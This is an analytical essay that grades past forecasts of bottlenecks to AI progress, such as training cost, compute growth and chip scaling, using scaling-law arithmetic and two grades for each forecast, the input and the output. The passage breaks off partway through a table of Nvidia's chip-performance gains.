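# The track record of predicted bottlenecks to AI progress, and its lessons for forecasters

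## What a bottleneck forecast says and how to grade one

A bottleneck forecast claims that a named input to AI development will run short by some date and that progress will slow as a result. The inputs people have named since at least 2018 include money, chips, memory bandwidth, electricity, training text and workable ideas. Other forecasters have claimed that no limit would slow progress before a certain year. Many of these dates have now passed, so we can check those forecasts. Checking them fairly requires some background on how developers build and run AI models, and a rule for what counts as right.

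### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Text enters as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the first phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors slightly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs, such as correct answers to maths problems, and penalise bad ones.

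Running a finished model is called inference, and it has two stages (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Reasoning models need a great deal of decoding because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

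All this requires compute, data, memory, power and algorithms. Compute is arithmetic, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these inputs, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. A model's data is the text and, increasingly, the images, audio and machine-written material it learns from. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

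High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips beside the processor, usually holds the weights and delivers them to the arithmetic units. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that during decode the processor fetches the weights, uses them for a single token and fetches them again for the next, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Engineers model the achievable speed as the smaller of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte fetched. When the bandwidth figure is smaller, doubling the arithmetic rate doesn't increase the speed. Bandwidth is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output so that adding more of the others helps little.

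Data centres need power to run and cool their chips. The largest are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, which is a wide range for forecasting. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post about an older forecast of AI timelines, gives an example in which physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7.

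### Scaling laws

Scaling laws connect the inputs to results. They are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs and then use to predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), published an influential early set. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed the form that most later work uses:

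$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The error is the sum of a floor, $E$, and two penalties, one for limited model size and one for limited training text. The floor is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, or six operations per parameter per token.

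The original estimates of the constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. The corrected values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

We can use these numbers to estimate the effect of a text shortage. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The corrected constants give it a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075, for a total error of 1.974. If its developers had a hundred times the compute and used it for ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the error would fall to 1.886. If they had no new text and used all the compute for a bigger model, the error would fall only to 1.909, which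 they could have reached with about twenty times the compute by increasing both equally. On this formula, running out of new text would therefore waste about four fifths of the new compute but still allow some progress. That progress would be limited, because the data penalty would stay at 0.075 however large the model grew. These estimates apply to one way of training, and a change of method changes the constants.

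### The links of a forecast

An invented example shows the parts of a bottleneck forecast. In January 2022 an analyst studies optical transceivers, small devices that turn electrical signals into light so distant chips can exchange data. Factories can make 10 million a year, and the analyst believes they cannot expand before 2027. AI data centres bought 1 million in 2021, and their purchases triple every year, so the analyst expects demand to pass supply in 2024. The analyst also believes nothing else can connect the chips, and therefore predicts that by the end of 2025 AI capability will be rising at half its old pace.

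That forecast has five links:

1. an estimate of supply (10 million a year);
2. a trend in demand (tripling);
3. a crossing date (2024);
4. the assumption that nothing can replace the input;
5. the inference from a scarce input to slower AI progress.

Any of them can be wrong even if the others are right. Supply estimates tend to count what exists or is already on order, but a widely expected shortage is a good reason to build more. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a four-year forecast that counts only the sites now under construction leaves out a whole round of building.

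A forecast of demand for training text can be wrong because the recipe for balancing model size and text changes. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. If compute grows fivefold each year for five years, the older recipe calls for about 8 times as much text and the newer one for 56 times. A forecaster who used the older recipe in 2020 would therefore have underestimated demand by a factor of seven, even with a perfect measurement of the world's stock of text. The newer recipe has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) redid the analysis with three different counts of the models' parameters, up to 15.2% apart, and got about 20 tokens per parameter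 each time.

The crossing date compounds both sets of errors. With steady growth on each side, the time until demand catches supply is

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/U)}{\ln(g_U/g_S)}$$

where $S$ is supply and $U$ is use today, and $g_S$ and $g_U$ are the factors by which they grow each year. For the transceivers $S/U$ is 10, use triples and supply stays flat, which gives 2.1 years from the 2021 figures. If the factories could really make 20 million, the crossing moves by less than eight months. If they can expand by half each year, it moves by about fifteen. If they can triple their output every year too, it never comes. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about a quantity and only slightly wrong about the date, but a modest error in a growth rate is much less forgiving.

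The assumption that nothing can replace the input is usually the least examined of the five. *The Bypass Principle*, an AI Prospects essay on how AI development gets around barriers, suggests this is because existing obstacles are "concrete and obvious in a way that alternatives are not." This seems right as psychology, but it is weaker as a forecasting rule because it can't be used to predict how long a bypass will take to arrive, or whether one will. Bengio and colleagues, for example, recall that the speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Economists have a measure of how easily one input can replace another, called the elasticity of substitution.

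The last claim in a bottleneck forecast is that scarcity will slow progress. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the leading score on its index of model capability, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute kept growing at the same rate, 5 times a year. If the pace of capability gains can more than double without a matching jump in the growth of training compute, then slower growth in compute need not slow those gains either.

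A shortage can also hurt others while sparing the leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and a finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Companies in that position may be able to outbid everyone else for scarce chips. Their customers would then pay higher prices and their smaller rivals would get less hardware, while work on the best models continued.

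Scaling laws do not settle the matter, because they are less reliable far from the data than they look. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for all the curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure produces. When extended to 300 times the largest run, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Prediction error is also only loosely related to how useful a model is.

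### Two grades and four verdicts

Suppose the transceiver factories sell out in 2024, as the analyst predicted, and purchases, which had been tripling, grow by only about a tenth. Engineers respond by moving traffic onto short copper cables and adopting training methods that exchange less data. At the end of 2025, AI capability is still rising as fast as before. The analyst was right about the shortage and its timing but wrong about the slowdown, so neither "right" nor "wrong" describes the whole forecast.

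Hence two grades. The input grade is the verdict on whether growth of the named input slowed as forecast. The output grade is the verdict on whether AI capability slowed as forecast. Both draw on the same four words:

| Verdict | As an input grade | As an output grade |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Growth of the input slowed roughly as forecast | Capability slowed roughly as forecast, because of the shortage |
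| Circumvented | The expected source ran short, but the input kept growing from another source | The input ran short or grew more slowly, but capability kept rising by another route |
| Delayed | The date passed without the shortage, which still looks plausible | The date passed without the slowdown, which still looks plausible |
| Not yet due | The forecast date has not passed | The forecast date has not passed |

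The transceiver forecast gets "real" for input and "circumvented" for output. If the factories had expanded early and sold out only in 2027, with capability unaffected in the meantime, both grades at the end of 2025 would have been "delayed". That grade understates the error when a forecaster's estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the size of a miss should appear beside the grade.

Forecasts that no bottleneck will hold back progress are graded the same way. The verdicts describe the limit, so "real" means that someone who predicted the limit was right and someone who predicted none was wrong. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* tested whether training compute could keep growing about 4 times a year against four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, data, and unavoidable delays within the computation. It specifies its inputs, a growth rate, and a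 year, so it can eventually be graded, but the verdict for now is "not yet due". The study assessed technical feasibility, so a slowdown caused by a lack of investors would not refute a finding that growth was feasible. Anyone who cites such a study as a prediction that growth will continue is making a separate claim, which needs its own grade.

### Hazards of grading

Vague wording is the most common problem in grading forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* contrasts a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The carbon dioxide figure is easy to check, but to grade the weather forecast someone must decide what "reliable" meant, already knowing how things turned out. "AI will soon hit a power wall" is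 vague about both "soon" and "wall". Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities, which graders need because a forecaster who gave a chip shortage one chance in five was not mistaken if it never happened.

People also remember forecasts selectively. They are more likely to retell a failed prediction of doom than a correct prediction that delivery times for some component would lengthen. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting relied on such anecdotes, with believers listing prescient forecasts and sceptics listing embarrassing ones. A list of failed forecasts that AI progress would hit a wall is therefore poor evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

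Some predicted limits are avoided because the forecast prompted people to work around them. A forecast of a power shortage may persuade companies to order gas turbines, and the shortage then never happens. A grader has to decide whether the forecast was wrong or helped prevent the shortage. The year 2000 computer bug is the standard example of this problem. The world spent as much as 500 billion US dollars on repairs, very little broke, and those who had urged the spending could say the repairs had worked. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, tested that defence by looking at countries that had done little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and confined repairs to critical systems, and Italy had no serious trouble either. Quiggin concluded that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems and that most of the money was wasted.

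To measure what a workaround achieved, a grader would need to see a second world in which the same shortage arrived and nobody found the workaround. The nearest substitute is a developer who lacks an input that its rivals have, such as a Chinese company under American controls on chip exports. Even that comparison is flawed, because a developer short of chips can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from the work of the rivals it is being compared with. The missing comparison matters most for the verdict "circumvented", because capability that kept rising at its old pace through a shortage might have risen faster without one, and a trend line can't show whether it would have.

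## Forecasts that training would become too expensive

Forecasters expected money to be one of the first inputs to run short. Their argument began with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems and found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose by a factor of more than 300,000 between AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics chips in under a week, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Moore's law, the old pattern in which the power of a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a factor of seven over the same period.

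Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5 times a year. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and kept agreeing to pay for them. Chips were improving far more slowly, so the cost of a record run had to be rising almost as fast as its compute. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually end the trend. But it thought the trend could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last another five years.

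### Budgets against an exponential

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the money would run out. The method fits in one line:

$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(B/C_0)}{g - p}$$

Here $T$ is the number of years the trend can last, $C_0$ is the cost of today's largest run and $B$ is the most that anyone could spend on one. Each year, compute grows by $g$ factors of ten and its price falls by $p$ factors of ten. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it. He set the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. He set the ceiling for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. He assumed that compute would double every 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI's post first gave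 (recorded in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, 2018), and that it would get ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years.

Carey estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 4.5 years for companies and 5 to 6 for the government. He made a small mistake in combining the two rates, so these figures are slightly too long. The formula above gives 3.5 to 4.2 years and 4.5 to 5.5. If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper still, the trend could last another three or four years, so his outer limit was about a decade, or 2028. He called all of these upper bounds and said the trend might well stop sooner.

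People who made this argument were so sure of it because even a much larger budget would extend the trend only slightly. When costs rise about tenfold a year, a spending limit ten times higher adds only about one year. The trend would therefore have been unsustainable even if Carey had chosen different budgets.

Lohn and Musser (2022), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same point in *AI and Compute*. They started from the rental price of Google's AI chips, about $450 for one petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, or $1.65 million at perfect efficiency. The trendline for the end of 2021 was just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million. If the trend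 continued, the cost of a single training run would pass the $3.5 billion price of the National Ignition Facility in October 2022, the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023 and a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, in October 2024. It would pass US GDP in June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, the GDP date moved only to November 2026, and if it did so every two years, to May 2027.

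Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and perhaps already had. They also doubted that enough chips would exist, or that engineers could coordinate so many of them. They therefore advised governments to train and attract researchers rather than simply try to outspend rivals on compute.

Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook and approved such budgets, had reached a similar view earlier. In July 2019, VentureBeat (2019) reported him saying that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. He expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, because nobody could keep up with tenfold growth every year. That December, in remarks quoted by Fudzilla, he said that the top experiments cost seven figures but "it's not going to go to nine or ten figures", because nobody could afford it. His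 forecast that compute growth would slow should be graded separately from his forecast that a run would cost less than $100 million.

The forecast that allowed the most time came from Epoch AI, which repeated Carey's calculation in 2022 using its own, slower estimate of the trend, with compute doubling every six months. At that rate, spending would take about 8 years to rise from Carey's $10 million to his $200 billion if compute became ten times cheaper every 12 years. Faster price falls and better specialised chips would extend that to 12 or 18 years. Growth would then slow to its older rate of doubling about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. Epoch AI gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%, the 12-year case 20% and the 18-year case 5%, so most of the weight fell on a slowdown around 2030. It labelled the results "projections, not predictions".

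### Paying more for less

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a short essay revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's chart was a reason to expect slower progress, though many people had taken it as a sign that very capable systems were close. If compute had been growing much faster than anyone realised, then each unit of compute had achieved less than people thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. On this reading, barring some major change, progress should slow "pretty soon", at a disappointing level. He noted that in other sciences, people treat fast-rising research spending as bad news. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more to produce new medicines at a slow, steady rate, and people don't take the extra spending as a sign that many more medicines are coming.

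This is a reasonable inference about the past, but as a forecast it also assumes that returns would stay as poor as they had been. OpenAI's chart couldn't show what the returns were, because it plotted image classifiers, translation systems and Go programs on the same trend line.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to measure how much performance on individual tests improves with more compute. Their best data came from ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In theory, halving a model's error takes at least four times the data, and the model has to grow in proportion to the data. Since training compute is proportional to model size times data, it rises at least 16-fold, which means it grows with at least the fourth power of performance. In the 1,058 papers they collected, compute grew much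 faster, with about the ninth power of performance for ImageNet, so halving the error took roughly 500 times the compute.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020) extrapolated the cost of reducing error on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. The best error rate at the time was 11.5%, at a cost of around $1 million. Reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost $10^{20}$ dollars, more money than exists. The paper concluded that deep learning would not reach these targets without much more efficient methods.

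The $100 billion estimate for reaching 5% error was less certain than it looked. It implies 100,000 times the compute, which means compute rising with the fourteenth power of the improvement rather than the ninth. Thompson and colleagues did find an exponent near 14 when they used a cruder measure of compute, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. With an exponent of 9, the same improvement would have needed about 1,800 times the compute and cost around $2 billion, so two defensible readings of the same literature gave costs that differed fifty-fold. Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022, using 1,527 papers. By then the best error had fallen to 9.0%, still at a cost of between $1 million and $10 million on their fitted curves, and the estimate for 5% had dropped to $1 billion.

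No model has reached the forecast error rate on ImageNet's original labels. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, a leaderboard updated in May 2026, still ranks the model from the 2022 revision first, with an error of 9.0%. This result fits the forecast but is a poor test of it, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and carry only one label. When experts reviewed the remaining mistakes of two leading models from 2022, they accepted nearly half of the answers as correct. On labels that allow more than one right answer, the best models score above 97%. That left little room for improvement, and there is no sign that anybody spent a billion dollars pursuing it.

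The compute turned out to be affordable. The 2022 revision estimated that the 5% target would take $10^{26}$ operations and described the cost of meeting such targets as prohibitive. Within three years, a company had paid for a run of that size. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, which according to Epoch AI was the first model in its database to use more than $10^{26}$ operations. But Grok-3 is a language model, and no company was going to pay that much for a slightly better image classifier.

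Lohn returned to diminishing returns in December 2023 with *Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023). The paper took a curve that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems and converted it into dollars. It estimated that a $10 million model would solve 64% of the problems, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model 91%. The record was already 94.4%, and its holders had reached it by adapting GPT-4 for programming. Matching them by scale alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars. Lohn concluded that ingenuity can beat spending. He also judged that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more, which now looks wrong.

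### What compute and training runs came to

OpenAI's trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. A 2021 post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, looked for larger training runs and found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Carey's own figures, and Lohn and Musser's, are consistent with this. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017 and GPT-3 took 3,640 in 2020, when the trendline was at 20,000. Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, although by their own calculations GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

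Lack of money can't explain this, because GPT-3 cost a few million dollars and Carey's lowest ceiling was $20 billion. Part of the explanation is probably that the line ended on an unusual point. Thompson and colleagues observed that charts of this kind combine increases in compute for the same task with moves into tasks, such as Go, that use a great deal of it. Growth that depends on such moves ends when researchers run out of more compute-intensive tasks, whatever their budgets.

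Growth then resumed at fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since 2020. That is far below the old trend of 11.5 times a year, and over eight years the difference compounds to a factor of about 800.

Brockman's forecast was the least accurate. Five more years of the trend would have multiplied compute by about 200,000. GPT-4, the largest known model when his five years ended in 2023, used roughly 90 to 250 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, based on the range Lohn estimated from its cost. Brockman's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of roughly a thousand. OpenAI's written version was more careful, referring to "several more years" and only warning against confidence that the trend would end, but the trend didn't last even one more year.

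The predicted ceilings on cost were no more accurate. OpenAI claimed to have spent $100 million on GPT-4, a little over three years after Pesenti had said nobody could afford a nine-figure run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and other research. Whether costs have reached Pesenti's ten figures therefore depends on whether one counts only the final runs, which had not reached $1 billion in 2024, or all the spending on developing the models, which was several times that. Carey's $10 million figure for AlphaGo Zero also covered development more broadly.

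Estimates of what a single training run costs today are not entirely consistent. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects from that trend that individual runs will pass a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. That record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars and has risen only about tenfold in the little over three years since GPT-4, which means it has roughly doubled each year. Either the cost of final runs has been rising more slowly since 2023, or the database lacks the newest and most expensive ones, which is quite possible given how little the companies disclose.

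Applying the two grades to these forecasts gives the following. A dash means that the forecaster made no claim about capability.

| Forecast | Input grade | Output grade |
|---|---|---|
| Carey: roughly tenfold yearly growth in compute must end by 2022 to 2028 | Real, but it ended earlier and not for lack of money | – |
| Brockman: the same growth lasts until 2023 | Real, so he was wrong, by a factor of about 1,000 | – |
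| Garfinkel: compute growth and AI progress both slow soon | Real | Circumvented |
| Pesenti: compute grows less than tenfold a year | Real | – |
| Pesenti: no run will cost $100 million | Delayed; GPT-4 reached it in 2023 | – |
| Thompson and colleagues: the compute for further progress soon becomes unaffordable | Delayed | Delayed |
| Lohn and Musser: the trend breaks by about 2024, and efficiency gains won't fully make up for it | Real | Circumvented |
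| Epoch AI: growth falls back towards Moore's law, most likely around 2030 | Not yet due | – |

The column of "real" grades makes the pessimists look better than they should. It follows almost from arithmetic alone that costs cannot grow tenfold a year for long, so anyone who predicted this was going to be right. A more useful forecast would have said what trend would come next, but most of the forecasters either didn't offer one or gave a ceiling that turned out far too low. Epoch AI, essentially by extending the recent trend a little further, made a median projection of about $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the largest training run of 2025. This was a good forecast, though slightly low, since Grok-3 passed $10^{26}$ in February of that year.

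Forecasters could also go wrong by extrapolating the wrong recent trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which covered systems published up to 2022, found that the cost of training the larger ones had grown only about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) since 2015. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was the most realistic estimate for GPT-3. Anyone who extended the trend from that figure would have expected a leading training run to cost about $30 million in 2024.

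### Why the budgets grew

Training compute grows when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more compute. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the observed 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, nearly four fifths of that growth came from bigger budgets.

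The forecasters had treated those budgets as nearly fixed. Carey based his on the 2017 research spending of Amazon and Google. Lohn and Musser compared training runs with laboratories and moon landings, which governments fund from taxes and never earn the money back. This was natural in 2018, because AlphaGo Zero earned nothing either. Carey considered the possibility that AI might pay for its own growth, but only in an extreme scenario where the whole economy grew tenfold a year.

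A much milder condition was enough for training budgets to keep growing, which was that companies could sell language models as products. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run and sells access to the model for $500 million a year. Its investors will then readily fund a $300 million run. Spending on the next run is limited by what people expect the model to earn, rather than by a research department's budget, and that expectation can rise very quickly. Investors can also commit money before the revenue arrives, which makes budgets grow faster still (and makes them easier to cut if the revenue disappoints).

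There were hints of this at the time. OpenAI's 2018 post pointed out that most neural network compute already went to running finished models for users, so companies could buy or repurpose much larger fleets of chips for training if they had the incentive. Pesenti was among those best placed to know. In Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, an interview from December 2022, after he had left Meta, he said that the returns on AI for advertising and recommendations had justified his team's entire budget several times over. He also said that scale was working "amazingly well", and that just before he left, Meta had switched on a new computing cluster after paying a "staggeringly expensive" price he couldn't disclose. He still found the cost worrying.

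Spending has since passed the old ceilings. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about twice what Carey thought the richest technology company could put into an experiment. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving its customers, though those customers are also why it has the money to spend. Bengio and colleagues describe hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data centre investments as a bet by developers that compute will continue to matter. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI gave that figure in 2018 as the whole world's hardware budget, to show how far away the absolute limits were.

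The limits on spending are closer now. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total stock of AI compute has grown, partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much that they can grow only as fast as total production does, and it thinks that speeding up production from a base of $1 trillion a year would take dramatic changes in the economy. Under Carey's formula, costs that start at $500 million in 2024 and rise 3.5-fold a year reach his $20 billion ceiling in about three years and his $200 billion ceiling in about five. If costs only double each year, as in Poleg's chart, they reach the same ceilings in more than five and nearly nine years. In 2018 costs were rising so fast that the choice of ceiling hardly affected the date. At today's slower rates, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date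 by two to three years, so a forecaster who wants to name the year has to estimate how much customers and investors will be willing to pay.

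## Limits of chip technology and construction speed

Bigger budgets explain most of the recent growth in training compute, and the rest comes from chips that do more work per dollar. For decades, people have repeatedly predicted that this improvement would end.

Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) in a given area. Over about fifty years, that number doubled every two and a half years on the densest chips. "The end of Moore's law" can mean that transistors stop shrinking, that computing stops getting cheaper, or that AI hardware stops improving. People often treat these as the same claim, but any of them can happen without the others. If transistors stopped shrinking, chips would still get cheaper as factory owners paid off their equipment, and designers could still rearrange the same transistors to suit AI better. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's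 chief executive, can therefore say without contradiction that Moore's law is dead, as he has for years, while selling AI chips that get much faster with each generation.

### The limit on clock speed

Chip makers have already run into one hard limit. Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a regularity known as Dennard scaling. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

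$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed, or how often it can switch per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor $k$. Capacitance falls by $k$, voltage falls by $k$ and clock speed rises by $k$, so each transistor uses $k^2$ times less power. But $k^2$ times as many transistors now fit on the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. The chip runs $k$ times faster and needs no extra cooling.

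This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because at very low voltages transistors leak too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink raises the heat per square millimetre by a factor of $k^2$ if the clock speeds up, and by a factor of $k$ even if it doesn't.

Sutter (2005), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, told programmers that processor makers had run out of room with most of their usual ways of making chips faster and were turning to chips with several cores that work in parallel. Intel's fastest chip was about to reach 3.73 gigahertz at the time. Two decades later, desktop processors peak at around 6 gigahertz. As a forecast about clock speed, Sutter's claim gets an input grade of "real".

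The "free lunch" was that old programs ran faster on every new chip without any effort by the programmer. Parallel chips help only with work that can be split into pieces. Neural networks split very well because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate the entries of the result separately. The end of the free lunch therefore did little harm to AI, although it hurt ordinary software badly.

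Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) warned in *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* that heat might soon limit parallel chips as well, because Dennard scaling had failed. The formula gives a rough idea of why. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, each doubling of the number of transistors raises the heat per square millimetre by a factor of about 1.4. After five doublings, a chip with the same cooling could run fewer than a fifth of its transistors at once, and the rest would have to stay switched off, or "dark". Designers of AI chips never eliminated this problem, but they mostly found ways to do more arithmetic with the same energy.

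### Transistors since 2021

In 2021 the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a planning document for the chip industry, projected that transistors would shrink until about 2028, after which manufacturers would have to stack circuits in layers. The half-pitch would reach 8 nanometres in 2028, meaning the centres of neighbouring wires would be 16 nanometres apart. The roadmap has since moved the 8-nanometre half-pitch to 2033, followed by 7 nanometres a year later.

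Late in 2021 a blogger who followed the chip industry disputed pessimistic forecasts, arguing that transistor density had stayed very close to its trend, that physics left room for far more, and that stacking and higher spending could keep AI systems growing even if shrinking ended. Four years later the same blogger reviewed the forecast and found mixed results. The densest chips on sale held only about 35% more transistors per area than those of 2021, while the trend called for three times the 2021 density. But density has often fallen behind just before a new generation arrives, and one was about to reach customers. On-chip memory, or SRAM, looked worse. The newest manufacturing processes at TSMC and Intel improve its density by slightly less than 20%, after a long gap. If on-chip memory stops shrinking, designers must give it more of the chip or fetch more data from separate memory chips,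 which have their own bottlenecks.

The forecast was least accurate about new inventions. The blogger had listed many exotic memory technologies, such as cells made of carbon nanotubes, and reasoned that with so many candidates, one was almost certain to work. Little has been heard of most of them since. 3D XPoint, which had reached the market, has been abandoned, and so has the custom Tesla chip that was the blogger's example of how to build enormous machines. The blogger concluded that having ten unlikely candidates had helped less than expected, and that the most boring solution is usually the most likely. In this case, chip makers put bigger stacks of the usual memory next to the processor.

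The roadmap's explanation for its slip is that packaging and cleverer layouts have made shrinking less urgent. For example, manufacturers can move the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front and lets them pack circuits more tightly without thinner wires. This explanation may be right, or it may play down a plateau. The evidence fits both. Either way, a 2021 prediction that shrinking would soon slow gets "real" for the input grade so far, and the further inference that AI would slow as a result gets "circumvented" for the output grade.

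A reader of the 2021 forecast added another forecast with probabilities, which are rare in this field. The reader gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI chips would do ten times as many operations per unit of energy by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundred times as many. By the four-year review, a rough estimate put the gain at 2.9 times, which extrapolates to about eight times by 2028. The forecast can't be scored until then, but it looks well judged.

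### Where the speed came from

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the gains in AI chips by cause. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) explained a thousandfold rise over ten years in the speed at which a single chip runs AI models. His lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) covered a 5,000-fold rise over 12 years, up to the Blackwell generation. The second figure for complex instructions in this table is derived from his other numbers.

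| Cause | Gain over 10 years | Gain over 12 years | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | Two more halvings at most |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× | About a tenth |
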